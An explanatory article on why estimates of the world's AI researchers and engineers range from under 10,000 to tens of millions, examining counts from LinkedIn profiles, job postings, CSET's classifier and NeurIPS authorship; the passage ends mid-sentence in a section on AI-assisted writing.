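# Estimates of the number of AI researchers and engineers worldwide

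## Who is counted, and why the first estimates disagreed

Companies use estimates of the number of AI researchers and engineers worldwide to judge how hard it will be to hire. Governments use them to plan education and immigration, and economists who model AI progress use them to gauge how much human effort goes into it. An AI researcher's job is to produce new AI methods or findings, though in practice the people making the estimates look for a doctorate, a paper or a job title. An AI engineer builds, trains, adapts or deploys AI systems, and may never publish anything.

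The highest published estimate is at least 1,400 times the lowest, mainly because they cover different groups of people. In 2017 the Montreal startup Element AI estimated that fewer than 10,000 people could create machine learning systems (software that learns from data), a figure that IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool* later compared with other estimates. The same year, *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书*, a white paper from Tencent Research Institute, part of the Chinese internet company, put AI talent worldwide at about 300,000 people. In 2018 Diffbot, a Silicon Valley firm, found 720,325 people with machine learning skills, according to Xconomy's *Diffbot's A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise*. The *US AI Workforce Brief*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), counted 14 million AI workers in the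 United States alone in 2018, about 9 percent of everyone employed there.

### The groups a count may mean

The smallest group commonly counted is people who publish papers at leading AI conferences. People with a doctorate in AI or a related field are usually a larger group. The group who build AI systems is larger still, since many engineers do so with a master's degree or less. The next largest group is people who list AI skills on a professional profile, some of whom have taken one online course. The largest is people whose occupation has some connection with AI, the group CSET counted to reach 14 million.

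These groups are only roughly nested. A doctoral student can publish at a top conference years before graduating, and a very good engineer may have no public profile.

The outer groups contain many people who do no technical work on AI. interface's *Technical tiers in AI talent* sorts a sample of 1.6 million people in the "AI talent pool" of 31 countries into non-technical workers, software developers and specialists in deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks). CSET has since counted a narrower group. Its *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, published in 2026, separates people who develop AI from those who use AI tools in other jobs and those whose tasks AI may change. The developers make up less than 1 percent of US employment.

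Specialists have never agreed on who counts as an AI practitioner. More than 150 experts struggled with the question in October 2019 at a meeting held by the AI Index, a Stanford project that tracks the field, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020). *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) concludes that no single number is correct, because the skills that matter depend on the kind of AI activity one cares about. It also notes that the skills required change over time. Free tools such as TensorFlow, Google's library for building machine learning models, automated parts of the work, so companies could staff AI teams with software engineers who would not have qualified five or ten years earlier.

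### Headcount, level and growth rate

The early estimates are headcounts. A headcount is the number of people in a category at one date, whatever share of their time they spend on AI, so a professor who teaches four days a week counts the same as a laboratory scientist who trains models all day. A full-time-equivalent figure adds up shares of working time, so ten engineers who each spend one day in five on AI count as two. This figure is a better measure of how much work goes into AI, but profiles and author lists do not include hours worked.

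A headcount can also be badly wrong about the size of a group and still right about its growth. Suppose that a method always finds the same fraction *c* of the true number *N*. The level is then off by the factor *c*. The growth rate is not, because *c* cancels:

ln(*cN*₂) − ln(*cN*₁) = ln *N*₂ − ln *N*₁

Dividing this difference by the number of years between the two counts gives growth in log points per year. A rise of 10 percent in a year is about 0.095 log points, a doubling is 0.69, and 0.86 means multiplying by about 2.4. Economists like the unit because growth in successive years adds up. *c* cancels only if it stays constant, which requires the same source, filters and coverage in both counts.

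### The 2017 figures

Element AI did not at first explain its estimate of "fewer than 10,000". It later told Bloomberg, whose article IndustryWeek reprinted, that the number came from a search for people who had been active at academic AI conferences over the previous seven years. Such a search finds researchers who publish but misses most engineers. It also misses industrial researchers, who have fewer reasons to publish, as Zwetsloot and colleagues point out.

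The European Commission's in-house policy centre repeated the number anyway in a strategy paper in March 2018, a month after Element AI had replaced it with a larger one. *Identifying AI talents among LinkedIn members* (Roca, 2019) traced the number in the strategy paper back to *The New York Times*, which had got it from Element AI's chief executive, Jean-François Gagné.

Tencent's total of about 300,000 included about 200,000 people in industry and about 100,000 at the 367 universities that the institute identified as doing AI research. The press often reported this as a range of "200,000 to 300,000", but the white paper gives one total. The people counted at universities were mostly students. A little over 6,000 were scholars, while more than 70,000, nearly a quarter of the worldwide total, were studying for master's degrees or doctorates.

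The industry part is also generous, because Tencent Research Institute counted every employee of an AI startup as an AI practitioner, including accountants and sales staff. It counted 78,700 employees at 1,078 American startups and 39,200 at 592 Chinese ones, which together would make up well over half of the 200,000. The institute acknowledged that it had no census to draw on and that it filled in missing values with averages of neighbouring entries. It also thought that fewer than 1,000 people were capable of leading the field, so readers could cite the same white paper as evidence of either scarcity or abundance.

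### The 2018 LinkedIn search

In February 2018 Element AI published a new estimate and the method behind it. Its staff searched LinkedIn and kept only the profiles that passed several filters.

To be counted by Element AI, a person first had to have a LinkedIn profile. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report finds Canada has third-largest concentration of AI* lists the United States first with 9,010 people, followed by the United Kingdom with 1,861 and Canada with 1,154. China is missing from the top three in large part because few people there used LinkedIn, and Element AI acknowledged that its sources were skewed toward the West.

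The next filter was a doctorate, with a condition on its date. The profile also had to mention AI along with specific concepts such as deep learning, computer vision, natural language processing or robotics. The last filter was coding ability, shown by experience with the programming language Python or the machine learning libraries TensorFlow or Theano.

This left 22,064 people, of whom 3,074 were looking for work. A stricter search for more specialised tools, such as Torch, Caffe and NLTK, returned 6,138 people. It was meant to exclude those who used "AI" as a buzzword.

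It is unclear which doctorates were counted. IndustryWeek reported that the count included only people who had earned their doctorates since 2015. BetaKit reported that it included only those who had earned them in 2015 or earlier, so that everyone would have some years of work experience.

Element AI's search more likely counted doctorates earned since 2015 than those earned up to 2015. Element AI also gave a looser estimate of at most 90,000, roughly four times as many people, and IndustryWeek attributes the increase to dropping the date restriction. If the search had covered only doctorates since 2015, dropping the restriction would have added everyone with an older one, which could easily explain a fourfold rise. If it had covered every doctorate up to 2015, dropping the restriction in early 2018 would have added only about two graduating classes, probably too few to quadruple a pool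 built up over decades. However, the reason BetaKit reports for the restriction, work experience, makes sense only if the search covered doctorates up to 2015. Element AI may also have relaxed another condition to reach 90,000, perhaps the doctorate itself, in which case the size of the increase wouldn't show which reading is right.

Whichever rule applied, the size of the count depended mostly on the filters. LinkedIn's own count from the previous year, which TechNode's *Is China really that far ahead in AI* (2017) used, was 850,000 AI professionals in the United States and 50,000 in China. Element AI's American figure, taken from LinkedIn less than a year later, was 94 times smaller.

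Roca, who worked with Microsoft and LinkedIn data, found that loose searches of profiles for phrases such as "machine learning" also bring in recruiters, public speakers and people who sell AI products. Roca trained a program on job advertisements to tell practitioners from these others and kept only the profiles it scored at 0.95 or higher, but still declined to give a world total.

### Diffbot's 720,325

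Diffbot's count, from December 2018, is more than twice as large as Tencent's, although it covers only machine learning and Tencent's covers all of AI. Diffbot sells a database of facts that its software extracts from the public web. The software searched résumés, personal pages, staff biographies, university directories, news articles, scholarly papers and the code-sharing site GitHub, in several languages, for "machine learning" and related terms such as "neural networks". It was meant to exclude people associated with a term for unrelated reasons, such as the drummer of a band called Machine Learning. According to Xconomy, people didn't need a doctorate to be counted, and the total included practitioners who could write code as well as engineers able to build whole systems.

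This approach reaches people whom LinkedIn misses, though coverage of China was again poor. It also relies on people's own claims about their skills. "Anybody can say they have ML skills," Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Axios in *AI talent is not monopolized quite yet*. Diffbot's data showed two and a half times as many people claiming those skills at the Indian outsourcing company Tata as at Apple, and Etzioni did not believe that Tata was ahead of Apple in AI. His objection is fair against using the counts to rank companies by ability, but 720,325 may still be a sound count of people who say they have the skill.

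All three firms had an interest in the result. Element AI sold AI services to companies that could not hire their own experts, so it benefited when experts were scarce. Gagné replied that the company wanted to push governments and universities to train more people. Tencent produced its white paper jointly with a recruitment website, BOSS Zhipin. Diffbot was advertising how much its database could find. Each firm's estimate leans in the direction that would suit its business, but the differences in definition are enough to explain the gaps without assuming bad faith.

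### Element AI in 2019 and 2020

Element AI (2019) repeated the exercise and produced two counts that are easy to confuse. A search of profiles found 36,524 self-identified specialists, up 66 percent from 22,064. A separate count covered papers at 21 leading conferences. VentureBeat reported that 22,400 people had written at least one of these papers in 2018, 19 percent more than in 2017 and 36 percent more than in 2015. About 4,000 of them had done work with a notable impact on the field, according to BetaKit's *Element AI report shows artificial intelligence talent leaving Canada*.

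The 2018 report's total of 22,064 and the 2019 report's 22,400 are close only by coincidence. The 1.5 percent difference between them does not measure growth in the field, because the reports counted different groups. The 2018 report counted people with doctorates and LinkedIn profiles, whether or not they published that year. The 2019 report counted authors, who needed neither a doctorate nor a profile to be included.

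The 2018 report did have a conference figure, about 5,400 experts, but it is a bad starting point too, because Element AI looked at only three conferences for that report and 21 a year later. A rise from 5,400 to 22,400 would be more than fourfold, but the reported rise was 19 percent. That implies about 18,800 authors in 2017, so Element AI must have recounted that year using the wider set of conferences.

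Even when each count is compared with an earlier count of the same kind, growth depends on the group counted. The profile count rose by 0.50 log points in a year. The author count rose by 0.17 in its latest year and by an average of 0.10 a year from 2015 to 2018. Some of the difference may be real, since a working engineer can move into AI faster than a newcomer can get a paper into a top conference. Some of it may reflect fashion. Roca warns that people add "trendy" skills to their profiles without the experience to match. And if the 2019 search kept a rule of "doctorates since 2015", it covered one more graduating class than the search a year earlier, so the count would have grown even if universities were awarding no more doctorates than before.

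The author count also misses some people. All 21 conferences were held in English, and the count could not include people whose only research was kept private by their companies.

In October 2020, Element AI (2020) changed the methods behind both series, so the new figures were not directly comparable with the earlier ones. It widened the profile search from researchers to the technical roles that turn research into products: machine learning engineering, technical implementation and data architecture. It did this to describe an industry in which, it found, few employees did fundamental research. For research, it replaced conferences with arXiv, an open repository where scientists post papers, often before peer review, because the limited places at conferences no longer reflected the field's growth.

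They also mean that the 2020 pool can't be compared with the 2019 count of 36,524 to measure growth. An engineer whose job and profile had not changed since 2018 could be excluded from the 2019 count but included in the 2020 one. A valid comparison would require applying the old filters to 2020 profiles or the new role categories to 2019 profiles, and the company's announcement doesn't mention doing either.

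## Counts from job postings and professional profiles

Element AI searched LinkedIn with a few filters. More recent counts use software to identify AI-related job advertisements or profiles from their text. CSET documented its 2026 count of the US AI development workforce in unusual detail. It used data from Lightcast, which collects job postings and workers' profiles from the web.

### How CSET identifies an AI development job

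CSET's experts judged whether a job contributes directly to the technical development of AI systems and whether it requires technical AI knowledge and skills, such as experience with the machine learning library PyTorch. They could answer each question yes, maybe or no. A job counts if it clearly contributes, whatever skills it requires, or if it may contribute and clearly requires AI skills.

These rules are a little looser than CSET's written definition, which requires both specialised skills and a direct contribution. They include, for example, a project manager on an AI development team, but not a cloud database administrator. CSET explained when it introduced the definition in April 2026 that the administrator's job provides general infrastructure and needs no AI expertise.

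CSET drew a sample of 56,000 US postings, partly from all postings and partly from those that mention AI or machine learning, to include enough AI jobs. Experts read 1,023 postings and labelled 230 as AI development. They judged by job title and duties rather than the list of skills alone, because a job that lists an AI skill may only involve using AI tools.

Labelling the rest by hand would have taken too long, so CSET wrote more than 60 rules for labelling postings automatically. Some rules use keywords. The phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counts for a posting, and the job title "attorney" counts against it. Other rules use a language model's answer to a question. These can distinguish a business analyst who helps a data science team develop an AI product, and so counts, from one who builds dashboards and needs only a general idea of machine learning. Software then used how often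 the rules agreed with one another to combine their results into a provisional label for each posting. CSET used 50,000 of these postings to train a classifier, a statistical model that labels any new posting yes or no.

To test the classifier, CSET labelled another 108 postings by hand, of which 45 were AI development jobs. The published error rates imply that the classifier found 43 of the 45 and wrongly accepted 7 of the other 63. It therefore classified 99 of the 108 correctly, or 92 percent.

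That is a good result, but the test is too small to show how accurate the national count is. Of the 50 postings the classifier accepted, 86 percent were AI development jobs, but with so few postings the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 93 percent. A bigger problem is that AI jobs made up 42 percent of the test set but make up less than 1 percent of all postings.

CSET ran the classifier on roughly 41 million postings from 2025. In the test, the classifier wrongly labeled 7 of 63 non-AI postings as AI jobs. Its error rate on ordinary postings must be far lower, or it would have labeled millions of them as AI jobs. But even an error rate of one in a thousand would add about 41,000 false AI jobs, an eighth of the total for that year. A sample of 63 non-AI postings is too small to measure an error rate that low.

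### From postings to workers

The classifier accepted 331,445 postings from 2025, about 0.8 percent of all US postings that year. Postings are openings rather than people, so CSET needed another step to estimate the workforce. For each occupation *i*, it multiplied the share of postings that are AI development jobs, *s*, by the number of people employed, *E*, and then added up the results:

AI development workers = Σ *s*ᵢ*E*ᵢ

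Data scientist is the most common occupation among the AI postings, but only 52 percent of data scientist postings are for AI development. If the United States had 200,000 data scientists (an invented figure), the formula would count 104,000 of them. The share for machine learning engineers is 94 percent, but some fall outside the definition, such as one whose main duty is to build mapping software with sensor data. Across all occupations, the formula gives about 519,000 AI development workers in March 2026, or 0.3 percent of US employment.

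The formula assumes that AI development makes up the same share of existing jobs in an occupation as it does of postings. CSET acknowledges that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The assumption probably does not hold exactly, because employers advertise more often for jobs that are growing quickly or that people often leave. If employers advertised AI development jobs 1.6 times as often, per worker, as other data science jobs, 52 percent of postings would correspond to only about 40 percent of workers, and the estimate in the invented example would fall from 104,000 people to 81,000. The formula can also undercount AI workers, because employers who move existing staff onto AI projects add AI workers without posting jobs.

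The gap between 0.8 percent of postings and 0.3 percent of employment could mean that postings exaggerate the number of AI workers, but it could have other causes. If technical occupations advertise more jobs per worker than the rest of the economy, the gap could appear even if the assumption were exactly right in every occupation. It could also appear if CSET used shares averaged over all its postings since 2010, as the 52 percent figure for data scientists is. In that case, 519,000 would probably be too low, because AI development jobs were rarer in the earlier years.

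Postings have other flaws as a guide to real work. Employers don't advertise every job, and they post some "ghost jobs" that they don't intend to fill. A posting may come from a standard template or describe an ideal candidate rather than the daily work. Managers such as vice presidents of engineering make up a large part of CSET's employment estimate but a smaller part of its postings. The formula may be partly responsible for this difference, since a few postings for senior managers can determine how many people it counts in a large group. CSET plans to study whether companies now want a different mix of workers from the one they have.

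### Why CSET's earlier definition gives 28 million

Under its 2021 definition, CSET would count nearly 28 million AI workers in the United States in 2026. To develop that definition in *The U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus and Mutis (2021) searched the tasks in a federal database of occupations for words such as "software" and "mathematical", then reviewed the matches by hand and settled on 54 occupations.

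Gehlhaus and Mutis counted everyone in those occupations, including graphic designers, marketing managers and aircraft mechanics. They reasoned that, with minor training, aircraft mechanics could build or repair hardware that uses AI. About 6.3 million of the 14 million people they counted in 2018 were in occupations they classed as product or commercial rather than technical.

They did this to measure the pool of people who could join an AI team with little extra training, and they acknowledged that many of these people did no AI work. Using whole occupations also let them draw on official data about age, pay and education. The result may help a government plan training programmes, but it is a very poor estimate of how many people develop AI. The figure of 14 million came from a Census Bureau survey and the figure of 28 million, eight years later, came from Lightcast's data, so the rise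 does not mean that the workforce doubled.

Many researchers instead count any job that asks for an AI skill. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* applies this method to Lightcast postings and finds that 2.6 percent of US postings in 2025 were for AI jobs. California had 170,881 of these postings, 17.2 percent of the national total, which implies about 995,000 nationwide. That is three times the figure CSET got from Lightcast data for the same year.

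According to Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings*, a posting counts if it includes at least one AI-related skill, which may concern AI ethics or governance. Lightcast updates its list of skills every year. Unless it also applies each new list to older postings, the count can rise simply because the list has grown.

### interface's count across 84 countries

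*Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank interface, gives a much wider count. It identifies about 1.6 million people in AI out of the 616 million in Revelio Labs' data for September 2025. Revelio Labs gathers public professional profiles and job postings.

interface calls them "technical AI professionals", but they include the non-technical group from its earlier study, now called Tier 0, which takes in people who work in other fields but are interested in AI. Software developers and data professionals are in Tier 1. The deep learning specialists, the only ones whom interface calls AI researchers and engineers, are in Tier 2. Germany has nearly 25,000 people in Tier 0, more than 75,000 in Tier 1 and more than 17,000 in Tier 2, so about one in seven of its AI professionals is in the most specialised group.

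If Germany's proportions held everywhere, the 1.6 million would include about 230,000 AI researchers and engineers. The true number is probably below 430,000, because the highest share interface's *Technical Tiers* (2025) found in any of 31 countries was 27 percent, in South Korea. CSET's estimate of 519,000 for the United States alone is larger mainly because its definition includes many data engineers and managers and does not require deep learning.

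A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, assigned each profile to a tier after writing out its reasons. It chose the right tier for 80 of 100 profiles that people had also classified. According to interface, the totals are more reliable than the individual classifications, which is true if mistakes in opposite directions roughly cancel out. They may not, because Tier 2 is much smaller than the other tiers combined. If the model wrongly promoted 5 percent of the roughly 100,000 Germans in the lower tiers and made no other mistakes, it would add 5,000 people to Tier 2, more than a quarter of the tier's reported size.

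The 1.6 million is also not a world total, because it leaves out China's domestic workforce, which Revelio Labs covers poorly, as Element AI did before it. Separate research cited by interface suggests that cities such as Beijing and Shanghai have more than 500,000 technology workers, but that figure covers all technology work, not just AI, so adding it to the 1.6 million would not give a world total.

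interface's 2025 study had also arrived at about 1.6 million, using data from 2024. It would be a mistake to conclude that the AI workforce had stopped growing. The number of people in the Revelio data fell from 659 million to 616 million between the two studies, so the coverage changed as well.

### LinkedIn's shares and rates

LinkedIn has more than 1.3 billion members, according to its *Building a Future of Work That Works* (2026). *LinkedIn data*, a methodological note on the OECD's AI website, explains that LinkedIn sorts job titles into about 3,600 groups and treats a group as an AI job if the work requires AI skills. LinkedIn judges this by how common those skills are among the people who do the work. It counts every member who holds an AI job as "AI talent". Data scientist is one of the AI jobs, so LinkedIn counts all data scientists, whereas CSET counts about half.

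LinkedIn gave a total for the United States in 2017, but it now supplies the AI Index with shares and rates. The 2026 edition reports AI talent as a percentage of each country's LinkedIn members, with Israel highest at 2.1 percent and Singapore next at 1.8 percent. It also reports how fast AI hiring is growing compared with all hiring, and how many AI workers countries gain or lose through migration per 10,000 members.

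The World Economic Forum (2026) reported a widely circulated LinkedIn figure that AI had created 1.3 million new roles, such as AI engineer. This is the number of jobs added, so it can't be converted to a workforce total without knowing how many such jobs existed before. LinkedIn's percentages for AI talent don't give a worldwide total either, because they cover only selected countries and a small difference in the percentage changes the total greatly. If AI talent averaged 0.1 percent of LinkedIn's members worldwide, there would be 1.3 million such people, compared with 13 million at 1 percent.

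### When a new label looks like a new worker

Companies that use LinkedIn's data service, Talent Insights, publish totals. *Scoring Tech Talent 2026* (2026), by the commercial property firm CBRE, puts the number of technology workers with AI skills in the United States and Canada at 751,000 in mid-2026, up 45 percent in a year. CBRE's earlier figures were about 325,000 in 2024 and 517,000 in 2025. The 2026 figure counts people who list AI or machine learning skills on their own profiles, according to the website The State of AI (2026).

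Most of the added workers may already have worked in the technology industry. CBRE's count rose by 234,000 in the year to mid-2026, while all technology employment in the two countries grew by about 200,000 jobs in 2025. The State of AI argues from a similar comparison that the count can't be measuring hiring, which goes a little too far because employment growth is net of job cuts. If a company hires ten AI engineers and dismisses nine other programmers, it adds ten AI workers but only one job.

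Still, some of the increase comes from people who did not change jobs. CBRE (2026) describes the growth in San Francisco and New York, more than 20,000 AI jobs each, as a mix of new jobs and existing ones that employers converted to AI-skilled roles. Some workers in the converted jobs have learned to build AI systems and belong in the count, but others may have only a new job title, and a profile doesn't show the difference.

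Listed AI skills can grow much faster than AI jobs, as they have in the United Arab Emirates. According to interface, the number of LinkedIn members there adding AI skills to their profiles rose 80-fold between 2016 and 2025. The AI Index finds that the share of members in AI jobs rose by 121 percent between 2019 and 2025. The periods differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap. In 2023 LinkedIn began to separate "AI engineering" skills, such as deep learning, from "AI literacy" skills, such as using ChatGPT, which makes it easier to exclude people who have only learned to use the tools.

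### Who has no profile

Comparisons between countries also depend on who uses LinkedIn. In the AI Index, AI talent makes up about 1 percent of members in both India and Canada, but AI workers may not be equally common in the two workforces, because LinkedIn covers less than 40 percent of India's. Its Indian members are probably mostly office workers and engineers, in which case AI workers are far rarer in India's workforce as a whole than among LinkedIn members there.

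LinkedIn normally includes a country only if its coverage there is at least 40 percent, but it makes an exception for India because of the size of its economy. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* made the same exception for China, which no longer appears in the LinkedIn rankings in the 2026 edition.

Even in countries with good coverage, some people keep their profiles private or have none. interface warns that this is more common where data protection is strong. Revelio Labs tries to correct for it by giving more weight to people in jobs and places that its data underrepresent. CSET and interface both argue that missing profiles matter less for AI than for most fields, since AI workers tend to be online. This argument is plausible for the United States and Europe, but it does not apply to China, where many AI workers are online but use other sites.

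## Counts from papers and conference attendance

Counts of paper authors cover researchers wherever they live, including Chinese researchers whom LinkedIn misses. The best-known series of these counts covers only the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), the largest AI conference by attendance.

### How the talent trackers work

The method goes back to MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019). MacroPolo, an American think tank that closed in 2025, started with the 3,824 authors at the 2018 conference and picked out the 1,087 with Chinese surnames. It drew 69 of them at random and looked up where each had studied and worked. It defined a person's country of origin as the country where they went to high school or, if it couldn't find that, where they attended university as an undergraduate. From this sample it estimated that 955 of the 3,824 authors were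 Chinese-born and that 59 percent of those 955 worked at American institutions.

MacroPolo gave a margin of error of 7.8 percentage points. That is about right for the share of people with Chinese surnames who were born in China, but the margin for where people worked is closer to 12 points. MacroPolo also assigned people to the country where their employer has its headquarters, so someone at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing counted as working at an American institution. This makes sense for comparing companies but understates how many researchers work in China.

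MacroPolo then extended the method to authors from every country. In 2023, its *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* compared the 2019 conference (1,428 accepted papers) with the 2022 conference (2,671).

Carnegie China continued the series in September 2026. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* reports that the 2025 conference accepted 5,823 papers with 25,677 authors. Carnegie China used AI tools to trace 40 percent of these authors, or 10,280 people according to the Chinese news report *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (凤凰网, 2026). The previous edition used a much smaller random sample. Carnegie China found that 41 percent worked in China, up from 27 percent in 2022, and 34 percent in the United States, down from 46 percent.

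If the 10,280 were a random sample, chance alone would rarely shift these shares by more than one percentage point. Other errors are probably larger. Carnegie China found that 57 percent of the authors had earned undergraduate degrees in China, while *The Economist* found that 51 percent of authors at the same conference had started out there. The two may have used different definitions. The AI tools may also have found some people's careers more easily than others', and tracing more people in the same way wouldn't correct that.

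### Whether 25,677 is a number of people

The figure of 25,677 could be the number of names on the papers, counting repeats, or the number of different people. It is probably the number of people. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview*, a page of conference statistics, tallies authors by country for 5,275 papers. It lists 12,046 for China, 9,058 for the United States, and 26,167 for the top eight countries combined, which is more than 25,677.

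That is more than 25,677, even though it covers fewer papers and only eight countries, so the tallies must count some people more than once. Some of these people may have employers in two countries, but most probably have several papers. One name appears on 25 papers, the most in the data. If 25,677 is a count of people, this one conference had more authors in 2025 than the 22,400 Element AI found at 21 conferences in 2018.

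### The "top 20 percent"

MacroPolo described the authors in its tracker as roughly the top 20 percent of AI research talent, based on the share of submitted papers that NeurIPS accepted, which was 21.6 percent in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. Its more select "top 2 percent" group seems to be based on the share of submissions chosen for oral presentation. The 2022 conference had 184 main oral presentations, according to a fact sheet from NeurIPS (2022), or just under 2 percent of submissions.

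The share of submitted papers that are accepted can differ from the share of submitters who get a paper accepted, because one person can submit several. If every paper had a 21.6 percent chance of acceptance, independent of the others, someone with three submissions would have a 52 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. NeurIPS (2019) found that 15,920 different people had submitted papers that year. The previous year's conference was smaller and had 3,824 authors, which is 24 percent of that number, so the share of 2019 submitters with an accepted paper was almost certainly higher than 24 percent.

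The bigger problem is that most of the world's AI researchers don't submit to NeurIPS in a given year. If 34 percent of all 25,677 authors worked in the United States, that would be about 8,700 people. This is 62 percent of the 14,000 active AI researchers that the research data company Digital Science counts there, according to 凤凰网, but 4 percent of the 220,520 American "AI authors and inventors" that Stanford HAI reports. NeurIPS authors are a selective group, but the percentage of researchers they represent depends on who counts as a researcher.

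The people counted through accepted papers aren't strictly the best researchers either. The count includes students who helped with one accepted paper and leaves out senior engineers whose companies keep their methods secret. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) acknowledges that the large number of submissions has made reviewing noisier, partly because the chairs have to recruit less experienced reviewers.

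### How fast NeurIPS has grown

The number of accepted papers in the three trackers grew by 23 percent a year from 2019 to 2022 and by 30 percent a year from 2022 to 2025. The amount of research people were doing grew more slowly than this in both periods.

NeurIPS raised its acceptance rate in the earlier period. If the rate had stayed at 21.6 percent, accepted papers would have grown by about 16 percent a year. In the later period, the trackers appear to have counted different parts of the conference. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in its main track in 2025 and also had a datasets and benchmarks track and a position paper track, so Carnegie China's count of 5,823 probably covers all three. MacroPolo's count of 2,671 for 2022 appears to cover only the main track, because NeurIPS gives a total of 2,905 for that year. Accepted papers grew by about 26 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, both in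 the main track (2,671 to 5,290) and in total (2,905 to 5,823).

Counts of authors would be better than counts of papers, but the trackers don't give author counts for 2019 or 2022. The count rose from 3,824 authors in 2018 to 25,677 in 2025, which is growth of 31 percent a year (0.27 log points). The datasets track did not exist in 2018, and leaving it out of the 2025 figure would lower the rate by a percentage point or two. If the 2018 figure counted some people twice, the true rate would be higher.

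NeurIPS has also grown much faster than AI research as a whole. Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 English-language AI publications in 2013 and 258,000 in 2024, an increase of about 9 percent a year. NeurIPS now attracts people from fields as far apart as statistical physics and psychology, according to its chairs. Some of its new authors were therefore already publishing research elsewhere.

### Conference attendance

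AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, made an early attempt to measure the field's growth by the number of people at its meetings. In *AI conference attendance*, it used data that the AI Index had collected from organisers and found 27,396 attendees at six large conferences in 2018 and 4,754 at six smaller ones. Attendance at the large conferences had grown by 21 percent a year since 2011.

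The AI Index still collects conference attendance figures, and its total for 2025 is about 101,120. The 2026 edition lists 16 conferences, but the individual figures add up to that total only if a seventeenth, the language-processing conference ACL, is included. NeurIPS alone accounts for 26 percent of the total. ICCV, a computer vision conference held only in odd-numbered years, had 7,730 attendees, so part of any rise from 2024 to 2025 is due to ICCV not being held in 2024.

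The total counts attendances, so a researcher who went to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR in 2025 is counted three times. If people went to an average of 1.5 conferences each (an invented figure), the total would represent about 67,000 people. Counting people more than once wouldn't affect the growth rate if the average stayed the same, but online tickets have made it cheaper to attend several conferences.

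Online attendance also makes it hard to compare years. According to NeurIPS (2025), attendance rose from 13,000 in 2019 to 22,823 in 2020, when the conference was entirely online, then fell to 17,091 in 2021 and did not pass the 2020 figure until 2025. The growth rate since 2022 depends heavily on whether virtual registrations are included.

| NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year, 2019–2022 | Growth per year, 2022–2025 |
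|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the talent trackers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 | 23% | 30% |
| Main-track papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 | 23% | 26% |
| All registrations | 13,000 | 15,530 | 26,382 | 6% | 19% |
| In-person registrations | 13,000 | 9,560 | about 24,960 | −10% | 38% |

Venue size can limit in-person attendance. Tickets for NeurIPS 2018 sold out in 12 minutes, and the organisers introduced a lottery the next year, according to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS proves machine learning at scale is hard* (2019). The rise from 8,648 attendees in 2018 to 13,000 in 2019 may therefore reflect added capacity rather than increased demand.

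### AI authors and inventors

The AI Index's figures on authors and inventors come from Zeki, a company that identifies people by their visible AI work, such as research, data repositories and new models. In 2025 it found 220,520 people in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The counts for the 21 countries in the AI Index's chart add up to about 523,000. Zeki's data leave out China.

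The AI Index calls these people "top" AI authors and inventors, but Zeki's threshold can't be very high, because the US total is 25 times the number of NeurIPS authors who work in the United States. Only 42 percent of the people in that total have a doctorate.

Zeki's coverage of East Asia also looks incomplete. It counts only 5,960 people in South Korea, about an eighth as many as in Germany. But in Paper Copilot's tallies for NeurIPS, South Korea has more authors than Germany, 1,120 to 924. Germany may well have more people who do other kinds of AI work, but probably not enough to explain an eightfold difference.

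Sinick and a co-author tried to estimate the size of the AI field for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, using data up to about 2013. They wanted to know how many quality-adjusted years of research had gone into AI, because they thought this would predict progress better than the passage of time. Microsoft Academic Search, then a large index of papers, listed 260,000 authors in AI, or 16 percent of its computer science authors. Adding neighbouring subjects such as machine learning and computer vision raised the share to 39 percent, but people who published in several subjects were counted more than once.

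Sinick and the co-author put more trust in counts of publications, journals and prizes, most of which suggested that AI made up about 10 percent of computer science. They found that AI publications grew by about 50 percent every five years from 1995 to 2010, or 8 percent a year, close to the AI Index's rate for the following decade. They did not try to estimate how fast the number of researchers was growing.

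### Work that companies don't publish

Companies now build most of the leading AI systems but write a small share of the papers. In 2025 they produced 87 of the 95 AI models that the research organisation Epoch AI considered notable, according to Stanford HAI. They accounted for 11.5 percent of AI publications in 2024, not counting authors with no known employer.

A gap like this would not distort measurements of growth if it stayed the same size, but companies appear to be publishing less of their best work. They wrote 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2021 and 6 of the 100 most-cited from 2024. The 2024 list may change as citations accumulate, though only a large change would reverse the trend. If company laboratories have been hiring while publishing less, counts of authors understate how fast the number of researchers is growing.

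### Larger teams

The average number of authors on a NeurIPS paper roughly tripled between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026). Some of the increase comes from collaboration between institutions. Teams also list contributors they would once have left out, which raises author counts without any increase in the number of researchers.

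As teams grow, the same person's name can appear on more papers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that the average team on computer science papers on arXiv grew from 2.64 authors in 2010–2012 to 4.75 in 2023–2025, while the average number of papers per author rose from 1.54 to 2.36 a year. Adding up the names on papers would therefore exaggerate the growth in the number of people by 53 percent. Counting each author once a year, as some models of AI progress do to measure research labor, avoids this error.

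### AI-assisted writing

If AI helps each person write more papers, the number of papers will grow faster than the number of researchers. Li and colleagues tested for this by dividing the credit for each paper equally among its authors, so that each author of a four-person paper gets a quarter. The number of papers *P* then equals the number of active authors *A* times their average output *Q*, and the growth rates add up:

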